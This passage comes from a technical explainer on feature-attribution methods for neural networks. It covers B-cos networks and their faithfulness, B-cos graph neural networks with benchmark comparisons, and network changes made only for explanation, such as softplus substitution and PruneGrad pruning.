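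Böhle and colleagues tried two remedies. They subtracted the average map over all classes, which removed the shared contribution of the edge and left a class-specific map. They also retrained the network with slightly different targets, so that the best score for a wrong class was zero instead of a large negative number. The retrained network used the objects mainly as evidence for their own class, and its maps focused on them. Retraining improved localisation by changing what the model relied on. A backward-only change leaves the model as it is, so using one to move relevance from the edge to the object would have made the map less faithful.

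### What an exact linear summary leaves out

The effective linear map divides the output exactly, but it treats $W(x)$ as constant although $W(x)$ depends on the input. DAVE makes the same choice for ordinary vision transformers. One could also differentiate the whole B-cos network, including the cosine factors. A B-cos neuron is homogeneous, because scaling the input doesn't change the angle between the input and the weights. Gradient × input therefore also adds up to the output, and it equals Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero. For the example neuron, the two maps are nevertheless quite different:

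| | $x_1=3$ | $x_2=2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective linear map | 1.33 | −0.44 | 0.89 |
| Gradient × input | 2.05 | −1.16 | 0.89 |
| Drop when set to zero | 1.29 | −1.51 | – |

The effective linear map is more accurate for $x_1$, and gradient × input is more accurate for $x_2$. Averaged over the three possible removals, gradient × input has an infidelity of 0.23, lower than the effective linear map's 0.38. This example shows that an exact total isn't enough to determine which method is more faithful, but because it has only one neuron, it doesn't show which is more faithful in a deep network.

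To see where the errors come from, let $x'$ be the input after some values have been set to zero. The drop in the output is

$$f(x)-f(x')=W(x)(x-x')+\big[W(x)-W(x')\big]x'.$$

The first term is the relevance of the removed inputs. The second term, which the map omits, measures how much the removal changes the weights on the remaining inputs. When $x_2$ is set to zero, the first term is −0.44 and the second is −1.07. The input then aligns more closely with the weights, so the cosine rises from 0.50 to 0.89, which increases the contribution of $x_1$.

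A senseless rule can give an exact linear summary, just as it can satisfy conservation. For example, $W(x)=f(x)\,x^\top/\|x\|^2$ ignores everything about the model except its output. The B-cos map is much better motivated because its weights are the ones the network applies in its forward pass.

In *SIC*, Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025) call an explanation faithful if it satisfies the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for Integrated Gradients. SIC is an image classifier that extracts features with a B-cos network and compares each image with selected training images. They report a proof that B-cos explanations satisfy the axioms. On the example neuron, however, gradient × input equals Integrated Gradients, so it satisfies them too. If both maps satisfy the axioms, the axioms don't determine which one better predicts the effect of removing an input.

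Experiments could answer that question, but Böhle and colleagues evaluated B-cos explanations with the grid pointing game in both 2022 and 2023. Their scores are strong evidence of good localisation but provide less evidence about faithfulness.

### B-cos networks for graphs

Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, applied the idea to graph neural networks. In the type they used, each layer adds a node's vector to those of its neighbours, then transforms the sum with a small network. Addition is already linear, so they only had to replace the small networks with B-cos layers. This gives a relevance value for every feature of every node.

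They measured the cost with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on NCI1, a dataset of chemical compounds tested against lung cancer cells, and from 0.79 to 0.73 on a dataset of compounds that may inhibit HIV. It stayed at 0.69 on a task of finding patterns in artificial graphs. On handwritten digits represented as graphs, it rose from 0.86 to 0.93. (Elsewhere the paper gives about 0.90 for the ordinary network on the digits, so that gain may be smaller.)

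Groß and colleagues evaluated the explanations on three tasks with known evidence. If the evidence consists of $k$ nodes, the score is the number of nodes in both the evidence and the set of the $k$ most relevant nodes, divided by the number in at least one of the two sets. They compared B-cos with Integrated Gradients; GNNExplainer, which searches for the important edges of each graph; and GSAT, which trains an attention mechanism to select them.

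| Task | B-cos | Int. Gradients | GNNExplainer | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes attached to random graphs | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Halogen atoms on a benzene ring | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

B-cos did best on all three tasks and took about a millisecond per graph, compared with 61 to 78 milliseconds for Integrated Gradients and around 300 for GNNExplainer. But Integrated Gradients was used to explain the ordinary network, while the B-cos explanations were of the B-cos network. Unlike the comparison on images, this one therefore can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the explanation method.

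$B$ had a different effect than it did on CIFAR-10. On NCI1, increasing $B$ from 1 to 2 raised the F1 score from 0.581 to 0.703. These networks had no other source of non-linearity, so with $B=1$ they could learn only linear updates. On the tasks with known evidence, the explanations kept improving up to $B=3$, the highest value tested.

Groß and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure whether an explanation is plausible. They argue that B-cos explanations are faithful by construction, because the contributions add up exactly to the prediction. An exact sum does not guarantee that the contributions predict the effect of removing a node, as the example neuron showed. In the benzene task, the contributions may not even add up exactly, because the network also adds a vector for each chemical bond and the map assigns no relevance to the bonds.

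The B-cos networks in these experiments were trained from scratch with B-cos layers. Groß and colleagues also cite B-cos LM, a 2025 method for converting pretrained language models.

### Changing a network only to explain it

One option is to replace ReLU with softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, while computing the explanation. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU whose derivative rises gradually from 0 to 1, so the gradient no longer jumps when a neuron switches on. In the two-unit network from earlier, the hidden sums at $(3,2)$ are 4 and −1. Softplus changes the output from 4 to $4.02-0.31=3.70$, and gradient × input from $(6,-2)$ to $(5.1,-0.9)$. Removing each input separately from the original network lowers its output by 4 and 1. The softplus values are closer to these effects because the second neuron, which ReLU switches off, now contributes to the gradient.

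Using the derivative of softplus only in the backward pass would give exactly the same map here, because the hidden sums depend directly on the input. With more layers, the two versions would differ. If the forward pass also uses softplus, the next layer receives 3.70 instead of 4, its gates shift, and the deviations can accumulate. The resulting map is the true derivative of a slightly different function. Changing only the backward pass keeps the original activations, but the resulting map is generally not the derivative of any function. Linse and colleagues compared these two options for leaky ReLUs, but they tested them in searching for images that activate a neuron, not in attribution.

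Pruning removes parts of the network instead of smoothing them. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, wanted gradients that reflect which features matter overall, rather than how the output responds to tiny changes. Their method, PruneGrad, prunes the network separately for each image:

1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to every hidden neuron, and multiply it by the neuron's activation. The absolute value estimates how much the output would change if that neuron alone were removed.
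2. Set the neurons with the lowest values to zero.
3. Compute the gradient of the pruned network with respect to the pixels, and use it as the map.

In a ReLU network, the product in the first step is the neuron's relevance under LRP-0. The method needs only two backward passes. Khakzar and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to choose the amount of pruning so that the output changed by 15% on average. For ResNet-50, this meant removing 70% of the neurons.

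They also found that about half of the neurons could be removed without changing the output. Those whose value in the first step is exactly zero can't add noise to the gradient. Either the neuron is inactive, so its gate is closed, or the output doesn't respond to it, and in both cases it passes nothing back to the pixels. Pruning can therefore change the maps only by removing neurons that did contribute, which also risks changing the model's behaviour.

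Even an unchanged output on the input being explained is weak evidence that the pruned network can replace the original, because their outputs may differ when part of that input is removed. In the two-unit network, $h_2$ is inactive at $(3,2)$, so pruning it leaves the output at 4. When $x_2$ is set to zero, the original network outputs 3 because $h_2$ switches on, while the pruned network outputs 6.

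For this reason, tests on the original network matter more than the 15% limit. Khakzar and colleagues report that PruneGrad outperformed the other gradient-based methods in the parameter randomization test, a pixel-removal test and remove-and-retrain. In remove-and-retrain, researchers delete the highlighted pixels from the whole dataset, train a new network and measure how much accuracy drops. This shows whether the pixels contain useful information for the task, but not whether the original network used it. The pixel-removal test gives more direct evidence about the original network, although Khakzar and colleagues designed it mainly to check that pixels with low scores are unimportant.
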